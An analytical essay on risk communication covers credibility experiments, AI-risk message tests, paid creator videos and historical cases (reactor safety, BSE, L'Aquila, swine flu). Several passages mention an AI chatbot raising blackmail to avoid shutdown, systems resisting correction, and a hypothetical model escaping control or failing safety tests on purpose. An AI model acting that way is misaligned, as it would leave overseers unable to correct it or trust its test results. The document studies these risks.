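Evidence on the other side comes from studies of more confrontational behaviour. Thürmer and colleagues distinguish advocacy, which mostly means recommending policies through the usual channels, from activism, which means protests and campaigns. In their first study, 491 Americans each read about two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and one who gave lectures and interviews. They rated the activist as slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. The effect used to plan the second study was only 0.15 standard deviations. The scientist who gave lectures also claimed to speak "as a neutral expert", while the activist described no strong divide between research and activism, so the claim of neutrality may have affected the ratings as much as the rallies did.

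The second study, with 636 people, compared a scientist arrested for blocking trains with one who taught, did research and organised lectures. Readers again saw the arrested scientist as less competent and more hypocritical, and this time they also trusted the scientist's field less.

These results seem to conflict with a larger experiment. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, told 2,856 Americans about a climate protest, either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience. An environmental scientist took part, endorsed it from outside, or did not appear in the story. Taking part did not damage the credibility of the scientist or of environmental scientists in general. But as Thürmer and colleagues note, the experiment had no scientist who stayed out of the dispute. It compared a scientist who took part with one who endorsed the protest, and both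 had taken a side. The two sets of results are compatible if readers find a scientist slightly less credible for supporting a protest movement in any way, and hardly care whether the scientist takes part in person.

Dablander and colleagues also found that the scientist's involvement didn't change people's views on oil and gas drilling or increase support for the protesters. A researcher deciding whether to join a protest about AI should probably worry less about losing credibility than about whether the protest will achieve anything.

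Party politics may do more harm. *Political posts on X could harm academics' credibility, new study finds* (2024) describes an experiment in which Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg showed about 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics. They found that expressing political views on social media can erode trust in academics. For now, Americans' views on AI risk differ little by party, but a researcher who mixes warnings about AI with attacks on one party gives that party's supporters a reason to stop listening.

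Mild advocacy can make a speaker more credible. Van Sebille and colleagues gave 996 Dutch people one of two texts by a fictional professor on replacing garden tiles with plants. One only explained the effects on city temperatures, while in the other the professor also told readers to remove their tiles and mentioned having done so at home. Readers found him slightly more credible when he gave this advice, mainly because he seemed to care more. The advice didn't make them feel more called to act, and people with little concern about the climate trusted him a bit less when he gave it. Few people have strong feelings about garden tiles, so advocacy on this topic is less likely to damage credibility than advocacy on a contentious policy.

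An experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, which Beall and colleagues summarise, may explain much of this. The researchers led people to believe either that most climate scientists aim to inform the public or that most aim to persuade it. A persuasive message then raised trust among people who expected persuasion and lowered it among people who expected information. An informative message did the reverse. People apparently object less to persuasion itself than to persuasion from someone they thought was neutral. If so, campaigners risk little trust by arguing openly for their cause, but researchers risk a lot by presenting a campaign message as a neutral finding.

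None of these experiments was about AI. Americans trust AI scientists less than climate scientists, so a loss of credibility may hurt AI scientists more. But many of them recommend independent safety standards, which 86% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll wanted. A researcher who asks for such standards is therefore probably in a position more like Dr Wilson's on coal than his on nuclear power. Only 30% wanted a halt, so demanding one alongside a warning might reduce the speaker's credibility more.

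### Which warnings about AI move people?

Several groups have tested messages about AI risk, and most found that a warning raises people's estimates of the risk at least a little. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for more attention to such risks, showed 500 American and Dutch people real news articles or videos about AI (Otto 2023, *Paper Summary*). Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a test of short stories about harm from AI on 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Every story increased concern, and the increase depended partly on how vivid readers found the story.

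At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

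The change in the median makes the event sound more persuasive than it was. Attendees chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it, but that group is too small to show much.

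The people who filled in both forms may have been the most enthusiastic members of a self-selected audience. They may also have felt some pressure to give the answer the speaker had just argued for, although the poll was anonymous. Neither this test nor the Observatory's had a control group. Both therefore show only that people gave higher numbers just after hearing a case for them, which is to be expected.

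*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw none. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

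Hoes and Gilardi designed the experiments mainly to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already doing, and so suits the technology companies. They found no consistent sign of such distraction. In their second experiment, people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce this result. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

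The finding is more credible because it doesn't suit the researchers' own sympathies. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes calling the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom". But the experiments tested only what readers worry about shortly after seeing headlines. A legislature with time for one AI bill a year could still neglect present harms in favour of extinction risk, or the other way round, even if its voters worry about both.

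The best tone for a message depends on what the speaker wants it to achieve. In an experiment for an Oxford master's dissertation, 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, with 9% of its readers giving the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause the most. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator by similar amounts. The hopeful article had a slightly larger effect, but the difference was not reliable.

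Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which weakened its effect on perceived risk but did not cancel it. Frightening readers can therefore help someone collecting signatures, but it is a poor choice for someone who wants a 10% estimate judged on its merits. The student warned that the analysis was partly exploratory. The study also used only one article of each kind, so something else in the texts could explain the difference.

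The largest question for campaigners is whether to mention extinction at all. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first among the themes, and children also did very well. Extinction ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

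This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them works. The extinction messages might persuade many people and still rank last because the ones about jobs persuade more. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme, and one odd message, about an AI therapist, lowered the mental health average. The test is also over a year old, and extinction might do better today, given how many Americans told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that they were concerned about human survival.

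Many of the people who ran these tests had a stake in the answer, and the tests mostly did not measure whether the warning seemed honest.

| Test | Who ran it | Did it measure honesty or hype? |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford dissertation | A master's student, with grant funding | Partly: readers rated the article's credibility |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Groups that want public pressure for AI regulation | No |
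| Hoes and Gilardi | Political scientists at the University of Zurich | No |
| Otto | A group campaigning on extinction risk | No, but it asked which media people trust |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | The event's speaker and its moderator | No |

Campaigners can therefore learn from these results which messages people find frightening or compelling. But researchers have barely studied whether the same messages make people think the speaker is exaggerating.

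### Leading with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause human extinction and want policies to prevent it, but they advise campaigners to begin with jobs, children and relationships. This advice is based partly on psychology. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives, though they admit that they borrowed these ideas from other subjects and have no direct evidence for them on AI. They also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 extinction statement, while searches for "AI regulation" picked up only in August 2025, when newspapers covered teenage suicides linked to chatbots.

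They hope for what they call spillover. A law passed to protect children from chatbots might require safety tests before release, independent audits, whistleblower protection and liability for harm. A regulator with those powers could later use them against a system that hides its goals. They compare this with environmental politics, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting agenda. They concede that spillover may not happen, and that a campaign could end with only age limits on chatbots.

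There are good reasons to follow this advice. The harms to jobs and children are real concerns, and a campaigner who talks about them isn't lying. In the surveys the paper cites, 57% of people in five countries worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking can honestly talk about breathlessness on the stairs before lung cancer, because the patient has noticed the breathlessness. Insisting on talking about extinction to someone who fears for their job can also look like contempt for their problems.

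The strategy becomes a problem when the audience learns of it, and it is described in a public paper and obvious from the title. Suppose a parent joins a campaign about chatbots and children, then learns that its organisers chose children because the topic tested well and that their own main worry is extinction. The parent may fairly wonder what else they chose that way. If campaigners would say whatever tests best, a listener can learn very little from them about which danger is greatest. The parent would also start to doubt their p(doom), even though it may be sincere.

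The doctor's patient has less reason to complain, because giving up smoking treats both problems. An AI policy might achieve only one of the two aims. A law that keeps chatbots away from under-16s might satisfy a parent but would do practically nothing about misalignment. The organisers would then have to choose between the members' goal and their own. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that companies could describe such a campaign as a moral panic, and a hidden motive would make this much easier.

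Most of the conflict goes away if the campaigner mentions both extinction and present harms. A campaigner could say, "I got into this because I think AI could kill us all. I'm also worried about what chatbots are doing to children now, and the same inspections would help with both." The message can still begin with children. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that mentioning extinction won't make people care less about present harms, which removes one reason for leaving it out. Mentioning it may lose some support, since extinction was the weakest theme. But if a campaign depends on supporters not knowing the main reason for it, better wording won't solve that problem.

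Researchers have less excuse than campaigners for choosing a theme because it tests well with audiences. People expect a campaigner, like a barrister, to pick the best argument for their side, but they expect someone who states a probability to be reporting what they think.

### Paying other people to give the warning

Some groups now pay popular video makers to cover AI risk because those creators reach far more people. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with another creator got 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, which got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, another AI safety nonprofit, has funded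 30 such projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made in that time dealt with AI's effects on society, which could mean automation as well as catastrophe.

The creators know how to choose words that mobilise. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot raised the idea of blackmailing people to avoid being switched off. The video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail deep in the paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The new title had a basis in the paper, but it put the most alarming detail where most people would take it for the main finding, and millions more will have seen the title than watched to the end.

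Opponents have criticized this funding. David Sacks, a former White House official for AI who now runs a political fundraising group, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's bad opinion of AI. Other fundraising groups backed by Meta and OpenAI make similar accusations while spending heavily to keep regulation light, so the complaint can't really be that only one side pays to be heard. But payment does change how much a viewer can learn from the fact that a particular creator is making the claim.

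After the sponsored episode, Hank Green told the newspaper that he takes all the views seriously but leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers would have been wrong to take the episode as a sign that he fears extinction.

Payment can make a video much weaker evidence of what its maker believes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of all science creators take extinction seriously. If 90% of that half would accept money to make a video about it, and so would 60% of the other half, then seeing a paid video should raise a viewer's confidence that its maker takes extinction seriously only from 50% to 60%. If 20% of the believers and 2% of the others would make such a video unpaid, then seeing an unpaid video, even one with the same script, should raise that confidence from 50% to 91%.

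Disclosure lets viewers work out which case they are in. It doesn't change the quality of the video's arguments, and viewers who can follow them may not need to care who paid. Disclosure probably reduces trust, because Beall and colleagues found that people trust a speaker less when they suspect personal gain. Without it, though, viewers may learn of the payment later from a hostile source. Concealing sponsorship may well reduce trust more than admitting it, as concealing mistakes did in the nuclear plant experiment that Eiser and White describe. But none of the tests of AI messages varied whether the audience knew about a payment, so nobody has measured either loss of trust.

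A bare "sponsored by ControlAI" also leaves out whether the creator believes the claim and who had the final say over the script, which are the things a viewer would most like to know. A creator could cover both in two sentences: "ControlAI paid for this video but didn't approve the script. I think they're right that the risk deserves attention but wrong about how likely it is." Sponsors may dislike the stated disagreement, but it gives viewers a reason to believe that ControlAI didn't approve the script.

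## What did it cost officials to play a danger down?

People who call a danger small can have as much to gain as people who call it large. Governments and industries usually want the public to stay calm, and their officials have sometimes promised safety on weak evidence. Inquiries and courts have examined three such cases: American nuclear reactors in the 1970s, British beef in the 1990s and an Italian earthquake in 2009.

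### Reactors and meteors

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission both regulated and promoted nuclear power. The historian Thomas Wellock writes in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that the commission's officials wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely, but for years had neither the data nor a method to prove it. Engineers had been trying to estimate accident probabilities since early in the Cold War, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. A 1957 government study estimated how bad a large accident could be, but did not estimate how likely it was.

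In 1972 the commission started a study to fill this gap, led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When the study ended three years later, a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had taken over as regulator. The NRC published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called by its report number, WASH-1400.

The worst reactor accidents begin when the core overheats and melts. This had never happened in an American commercial reactor of the type the team studied, so they couldn't count past cases and instead broke the accident into steps. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree works backwards from a failed safety system to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could have caused the failure. Engineers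 knew roughly how often pumps and valves fail, so the team could combine those rates to estimate the chance of a meltdown.

Risk estimates can be badly wrong if they treat failures with a common cause as independent. If a reactor has two emergency pumps that each fail one time in 100, and the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in 10,000. But if a fire or a maintenance mistake also disables both pumps one time in 1,000, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000, so even a rare shared cause can make them fail together eleven times as often.

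Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They estimated how many people would die under 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and population. The study's executive summary compared the results with other dangers. With 100 reactors running, the estimated yearly chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people was one in a million, about the same as the chance of a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American population centre.

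According to a footnote, the main charts counted only people who would die soon after the accident, and the comparison with meteors left out those who would get cancer later. By the summary's figures, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would kill fewer than ten people quickly. It would also cause about 170 cancers a year at first, most of them spread over a few decades, so the total could run into the thousands.

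Critics attacked the study so strongly that in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included past critics and defenders. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but not the way the team had used it. They couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, because the team had probably made reactors look too safe by treating failures with a common cause poorly, but had also given operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency. The reviewers were certain, though, that the error ranges were far too narrow. The study's summary had allowed for the probabilities being wrong by a factor of five either way. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen's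 team had understated the risk, only that it had greatly understated its uncertainty.

Lewis and colleagues were harsher about the executive summary, the only part most politicians and members of the public read. They found that it didn't really summarise the study and had a "generally soothing tone". Commenters on the draft had often asked the team to label the deaths in the charts "early fatalities", but it hadn't. The team had also assured critics that contaminated groundwater would leave even a fairly small river well within the legal limit for radioactive strontium. The reviewers redid the calculation with the team's own numbers and found that the river would exceed the limit by a factor of ten.

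On January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Its chairman sent members of Congress a statement that the commission no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie 1979). In a 1975 press release, the commission had called the same estimate "objective and meaningful". Wellock reports that a later head of reactor regulation recalled that the withdrawal had "a chilling effect on the staff". By overselling the results, officials had discredited a method that was good at finding weak points in reactors.

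Ten weeks later, a minor fault at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania confused the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. At the study's rate, the 72 reactors then operating in the United States should have had a core melt about once in 280 years. One accident can't show how wrong that estimate was. The study had also predicted that a typical core melt would kill nobody, and Three Mile Island probably killed nobody.

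The study had also identified small leaks and operator mistakes as major contributors to the risk of a core melt, and both played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that regulators were not acting on those findings. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the company that supplied the reactor had warned that operators had wrongly turned off the emergency cooling in a previous incident, but nobody sent out new instructions.

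*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, put much of the blame on attitudes. After years with no known harm to any member of the public, "the belief that nuclear power plants are sufficiently safe grew into a conviction". It's hard to know how much the study contributed to that conviction. But an agency that spends years telling the public a technology is safe may also convince its own staff, who are supposed to look for problems.

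### "Beef is safe"

BSE, or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread through British cattle because farmers gave them feed made from other cattle. Vets confirmed the first cases in 1986. Scientists at first expected it to behave like scrapie, a similar sheep disease that doesn't seem to infect people. Some civil servants were less sure, and ministers knew of their concerns by February 1988, according to a speaker in a House of Commons debate (Hansard, 2001).

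The government took the possibility that BSE could infect people seriously enough to ban cattle brains and spinal cords from human food. But it kept telling the public that beef was safe to eat and that nothing showed people could catch BSE (Los Angeles Times, *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*). In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger to show his confidence (The Irish Times, *Avoiding a health scare led on to a national tragedy*). Vets had just found a similar disease in a cat, which suggested that BSE could infect animals that scrapie did not.

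On March 20, 1996, ministers told Parliament that ten young people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that they had probably caught it from exposure to BSE. The European Union banned exports of British beef within days. Fewer than 200 people in Britain have died of the new form.

The judge Lord Phillips led the BSE Inquiry into what had gone wrong. Its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) concludes that the government had not hidden the growing knowledge about BSE, but had never told the public that scientists now thought the disease more likely to infect people. Some official statements also didn't mention that beef was safe only if slaughterhouses followed the precautions. People who heard that beef was safe therefore concluded that BSE couldn't infect them, a much stronger claim that the evidence didn't support.

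Not mentioning the precautions may have made beef less safe. The Commons speaker noted that the inquiry found serious failures in enforcing them. Slaughterhouse workers and inspectors who think BSE is harmless to people have little reason to make sure that every piece of spinal cord is removed.

Ministers believed the risk was remote and feared that people would panic, so they followed what the inquiry called an approach "whose object was sedation", though Phillips did not accuse them of lying. Their ministry was also responsible for the farming industry, which needed people to keep buying beef. In 1996 the government had to announce terrible news and also explain why it had told people for years that there was nothing to worry about. It would still have had to announce the news if it had said "BSE probably can't infect people, but we aren't certain, so we've banned the riskiest parts of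 the animal", but it would not have had false reassurances to explain.

The BSE Inquiry called the impression that BSE couldn't infect people "a significant factor" in the public's feeling of betrayal. The inquiry couldn't measure how much trust a franker government would have lost. But its conclusion agrees with the vaccine experiment in which a health authority that admitted uncertainty at the start kept more trust when its finding changed.

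### L'Aquila

In early 2009, months of small tremors frightened people in the Italian city of L'Aquila. On March 31 the government's Major Risks Commission, a panel of experts, met there. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, told a television reporter that there was no danger and that scientists saw the tremors as favourable because they were releasing energy. A cluster of small tremors actually makes a large earthquake somewhat more likely, though still improbable. Six days later an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people.

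Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter over 29 of the deaths, Eos reports. They argued that these victims would have followed the local custom of going outdoors after a tremor, but stayed in bed because of the official reassurance. In 2012 Judge Marco Billi sentenced all seven men to six years in prison.

Judge Billi held that the scientists convicted in Italy had failed to "discharge their duties under the law" by giving a "superficial, approximate and generic" analysis of the earthquake risk, according to ScienceAlert. He explicitly rejected the idea, which many people believed, that they were convicted for failing to predict an earthquake. In 943 pages of written reasons, he accused the defendants of taking part uncritically in a "media operation" ordered by the head of Civil Protection, according to Physics World.

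An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. It cleared him over 16 of the deaths and convicted him over the other 13, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). The only person whose conviction survived was the official who had told the public there was no danger. The scientists' acquittal cleared them of a crime but did not establish that they had communicated well.

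The case shows why a failed prediction should be distinguished from a misleading statement. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of a large earthquake in a given week is normally 1 in 100,000, and that a cluster of tremors raises it to 1 in 1,000. A seismologist who gives both figures has made no mistake, even if the earthquake comes. After hearing them, most residents would probably stay at home, and a few in old stone houses might sleep in the car. An official who says "no danger" has misled residents even if the earthquake never comes, because they can no longer make that choice for themselves. In 999 cases out of 1,000 there will be no large earthquake, and nobody will notice that the statement was misleading.

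### When does "no evidence of danger" mean something?

In all three cases, officials or their audiences treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence that there was no danger. How reasonable this is depends on how likely a search was to find the danger if it was there. Someone who searches a small room for an elephant and doesn't find one has excellent evidence that there isn't one.

Doctors in 1990 were very unlikely to have found human cases of BSE, because the disease takes years to develop. People who caught it in the late 1980s mostly showed no symptoms until the mid-1990s. Suppose an official in 1990 thought there was a 20% chance that BSE could infect people, and that if it could, there was a 5% chance that doctors would already have noticed a case. The lack of cases should then have lowered the official's estimate only from 20% to about 19%. If the disease developed within weeks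 and doctors had a 90% chance of noticing it, the lack of cases would have lowered the estimate to 2.4%. An official could have truthfully said "There is no evidence that BSE infects people" in both situations.

The safety record of American reactors was almost as uninformative. When the Rasmussen team finished, reactors of the relevant types had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. The chance of such a record was 99% if the true rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and still 82% if the rate was 20 times higher, at 1 in 1,000.

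Officials are more likely to overlook this when they want people to stay calm. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted the country to build reactors, the British government wanted people to eat beef, and Italian officials wanted to stop a panic. They could all reassure the public without inventing facts, by ending their explanations after the comforting part.

### A president and a sceptic on AI

In September 2026, reporters asked President Donald Trump whether he had concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, as Constantin reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026). Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had been calling for a slowdown that week. Trump said he worried that the United States would be "in a very bad position" if it didn't win the AI race, and that it led China by about a year.

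In the remarks Constantin reports, Trump gave no reason for thinking that extinction is unlikely. He also had a motive to dismiss the risk, since frightened voters might demand a slowdown that would use up the American lead. A president with his priorities might well give the same answer whether his advisers put the risk at 0.01% or 10%, so his answer gives listeners little reason to change their own estimates. Competition with China may be a good reason to accept some risk, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small, just as the value of the beef trade wasn't evidence about the risk from BSE.

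Yann LeCun puts the chance of extinction at effectively zero and gives reasons that listeners can examine. He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. People often want power because they evolved in social groups where power helped them survive and have children. AI systems didn't evolve that way, so he sees no reason they would want to rule over anybody unless engineers build them to.

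This is a good reply to anyone who imagines AI as an ambitious person, but a weaker one to the argument from instrumental convergence, in which an AI need not want power for its own sake. LeCun answers that engineers can give AI systems objectives and built-in limits that keep them obedient. The disagreement is then about whether engineers can do this reliably for systems much more capable than people. Researchers can at least look for early signs. It would support LeCun if today's systems resisted correction only when somebody had trained them to, and count against him if they often resisted without such training.

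LeCun has founded an AI company, so he might also benefit if people worried less. But a listener can assess his argument without trusting him, which isn't possible with a bare statement that there is nothing to fear.

The sceptics may well be right. The superforecasters' low estimates support them, and some alarms have proved excessive. The three historical cases also give a biased picture of reassurance, because governments hold inquiries after disasters, and nobody investigates an official who told people to stay calm and turned out to be right. The cases therefore show how reassurance can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

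### What a supported reassurance would include

A reassuring statement deserves more weight if the speaker would have said something different had the evidence been worse. Suppose a company wants to tell the public that a new AI model can't escape human control. "We have seen no evidence that our model is dangerous" could be true of a company that never looked. An imaginary company that did look might say this:

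> We don't think this model could copy itself to a computer outside our control. Outside testers gave it 200 chances to do so, and it failed every time. This statement applies only to the current version, running with our published security measures, which inspectors check every month. If the model succeeds even once, we'll withdraw the statement and shut the model down.

From 200 failures in a row, a listener can work out that the model's true success rate is probably below 1.5%, provided the tests resemble real use. If the rate were 1.5% or higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing that result. Even a rate below 1.5% may be far too high, because a widely used model could get millions of chances. The Rasmussen team had a similar problem, since a short record without an event can't show that the event is extremely rare.

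The failures would also mean much less if the model recognised the tests and failed on purpose. The testers could partly check for this by training a copy of the model to escape. If the copy learned to do so after very little training, the original probably had most of the ability already. A company that reports 200 failures without having tried this is leaving out information listeners need.

The company's statement is also about one specific danger from one model. A company could truthfully quote Evan Hubinger's view that the risk from present models is low and leave out his much higher estimate for the next decade. Many people would take the quote as reassurance about AI in general. The reactor summary did something similar when it compared only immediate deaths and left the cancers for later pages.

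The mention of inspectors comes from the British beef case. If a model is safe only while certain security measures are in place, the public and the company's own staff need to know what those measures are and whether anyone is checking them. Staff who hear only "our model is safe" might conclude that the measures don't matter.

Even a reassurance with all these features can be wrong. Rasmussen's team spent three years on their study, published their methods, gave error ranges and invited comments, but they handled some of the best comments badly. So before relying on a company's reassurance, a listener should find out what its strongest critics said about the tests and whether the company answered them.

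## What happens to those who warn of a disaster that does not come?

People who warn of a disaster that does not come can look foolish or dishonest, even when the danger was real. When someone correctly puts a risk at 10%, nothing will happen nine times out of ten. Anyone who honestly gives such warnings should therefore expect to have to explain why the disaster did not happen.

### Swine flu in 1976

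In January 1976, flu broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey. One of them died, and laboratories found that he and several others had caught a type of flu normally seen in pigs. Many scientists thought a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 was immune to the new virus. Blood tests later suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it, so it could clearly spread between people.

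David Sencer, the head of the US Center for Disease Control, warned in a memo of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the following winter and recommended vaccinating the whole population. The warning became more definite on its way to the White House. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) quotes a note in which the health secretary, David Mathews, told the White House budget director that the virus was projected to "kill one million Americans in 1976". The experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranged from about 2% to 20%, but Sencer included no figure in his memo.

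On March 24, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Russell Alexander, one of the government's outside advisers, would have preferred to make the vaccine and store it until a pandemic was clearly under way. Neustadt and Fineberg report that he argued for this so mildly that some colleagues hardly remembered it. A good argument against waiting was that flu can cross a country in weeks, while vaccinating 200 million people takes months.

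Vaccinations began in October, after Congress agreed that the government would take on the manufacturers' liability for side effects. By December about 40 million people had received the vaccine, and doctors were reporting cases among them of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that often causes paralysis and sometimes kills. The government stopped the programme. Later studies estimated the extra risk at about 1 in 100,000, or around 400 cases. The virus never caused an outbreak outside Fort Dix.

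Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in early 1977, gave Sencer's job to someone else. Less than two weeks after taking office, Califano had to decide whether to release flu vaccine that the government had withheld because of the link with Guillain-Barré syndrome. He asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor, to find out what had gone wrong.

They blamed "overconfidence by specialists in theories spun from meager evidence", and health officials' zeal to make their political superiors do the right thing. They also thought the government had decided more in March than it needed to, and had made no plans to reconsider. Ford could have ordered the vaccine in March and waited until September to decide whether to use it. By then, the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak. Their chapter *Reflections* takes up a recommendation from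 Congress's auditors that programmes based on very limited evidence should have fixed dates for review.

Fineberg still put overconfidence first when the World Health Organization (WHO) interviewed him for *Swine flu of 1976* (2009). He pointed out that major flu pandemics come only about three times a century. A specialist may see two or three in a career and has a lot of time to theorise between them, whereas AI researchers have seen no AI catastrophes.

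The experts' estimates may have been right even though swine flu never arrived. Suppose there was a 10% chance of a pandemic as bad as the one in 1957, which killed roughly 70,000 Americans. The expected number of deaths was 7,000, far more than the few dozen that the vaccine may have caused, so making the vaccine was reasonable. But officials had presented a possibility as a prediction. If Ford had announced a one-in-ten chance of a pandemic and said that a decision on vaccinating people would come in September, a summer without an outbreak would have been good news rather than an embarrassment.

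### The 2009 pandemic and its paid advisers

In June 2009, WHO declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 flu. The pandemic was real, but much milder than governments had prepared for. WHO had counted about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths by August 2010, though researchers later estimated the true number at 150,000 to 575,000. Britain and France had ordered far more vaccine than they needed, and tried to cancel contracts and sell the surplus. *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, quoted an investment bank's estimate that drug companies had made $7 billion to $10 billion from vaccines.

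The BMJ published the editorial in June 2010 alongside an investigation, *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010). The investigation reported that three key scientists behind WHO's 2004 guidance on using vaccines and antiviral drugs in a pandemic had done paid work for makers of such drugs, which stood to gain from the guidance. WHO had never publicly disclosed this. It also kept secret the names of the emergency committee members who advised its director general, Margaret Chan, on declaring the pandemic. WHO said this protected them from outside pressure.

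The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer said in the same article that WHO's estimate of 2 billion likely cases had no scientific basis, and that the organisation had not communicated the uncertainty. This criticism does not depend on whether any adviser had taken money from a drug company.

Chan replied that commercial interests had entered her decisions "at no time, not for one second" (Mara, 2010, *WHO's Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*). Meanwhile, a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly had accused WHO of causing a waste of public money. WHO denied undue influence from industry and said it had proper procedures for conflicts of interest, according to CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions*. WHO had also commissioned an independent review. De Waal (2010) worried about a "cry wolf" effect, in which governments would be slower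 to listen to WHO in a real crisis.

The review committee, chaired by Fineberg, reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing, and none that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. It thought critics who inferred a hidden commercial motive had overlooked a simpler one, public health officials' desire to prevent disease. But it found WHO's rules for disclosing and managing advisers' conflicts of interest inadequate, and criticised the secrecy about the emergency committee. WHO also had no consistent way to describe the pandemic's severity, and had invited suspicion by removing a phrase about "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics on its website shortly before declaring one.

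A plot at WHO to sell drugs would probably have left letters or witnesses, so the committee's failure to find any is good evidence that there was no plot. Its finding is much weaker evidence that the advisers were unbiased. An adviser who has worked for a drug company for years may sincerely come to think better of its drugs, and this leaves no trace in the files.

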